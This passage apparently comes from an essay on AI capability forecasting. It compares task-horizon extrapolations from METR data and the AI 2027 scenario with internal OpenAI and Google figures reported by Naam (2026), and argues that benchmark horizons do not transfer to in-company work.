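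Whether a forecast looks accurate can also depend on which outcome it is scored against. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their real research work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data and ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

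METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, so these ratios don't show that the extrapolations failed to predict METR's own measurements. If the two kinds of horizon always differed by the same factor, a forecaster could convert one into the other and keep the same slope. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, so the slope may differ too. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is more than the full width of any one-year interval calculated here for the invented series. An interval for METR's benchmark therefore can't also serve as an interval for the work that AI can do inside a company.
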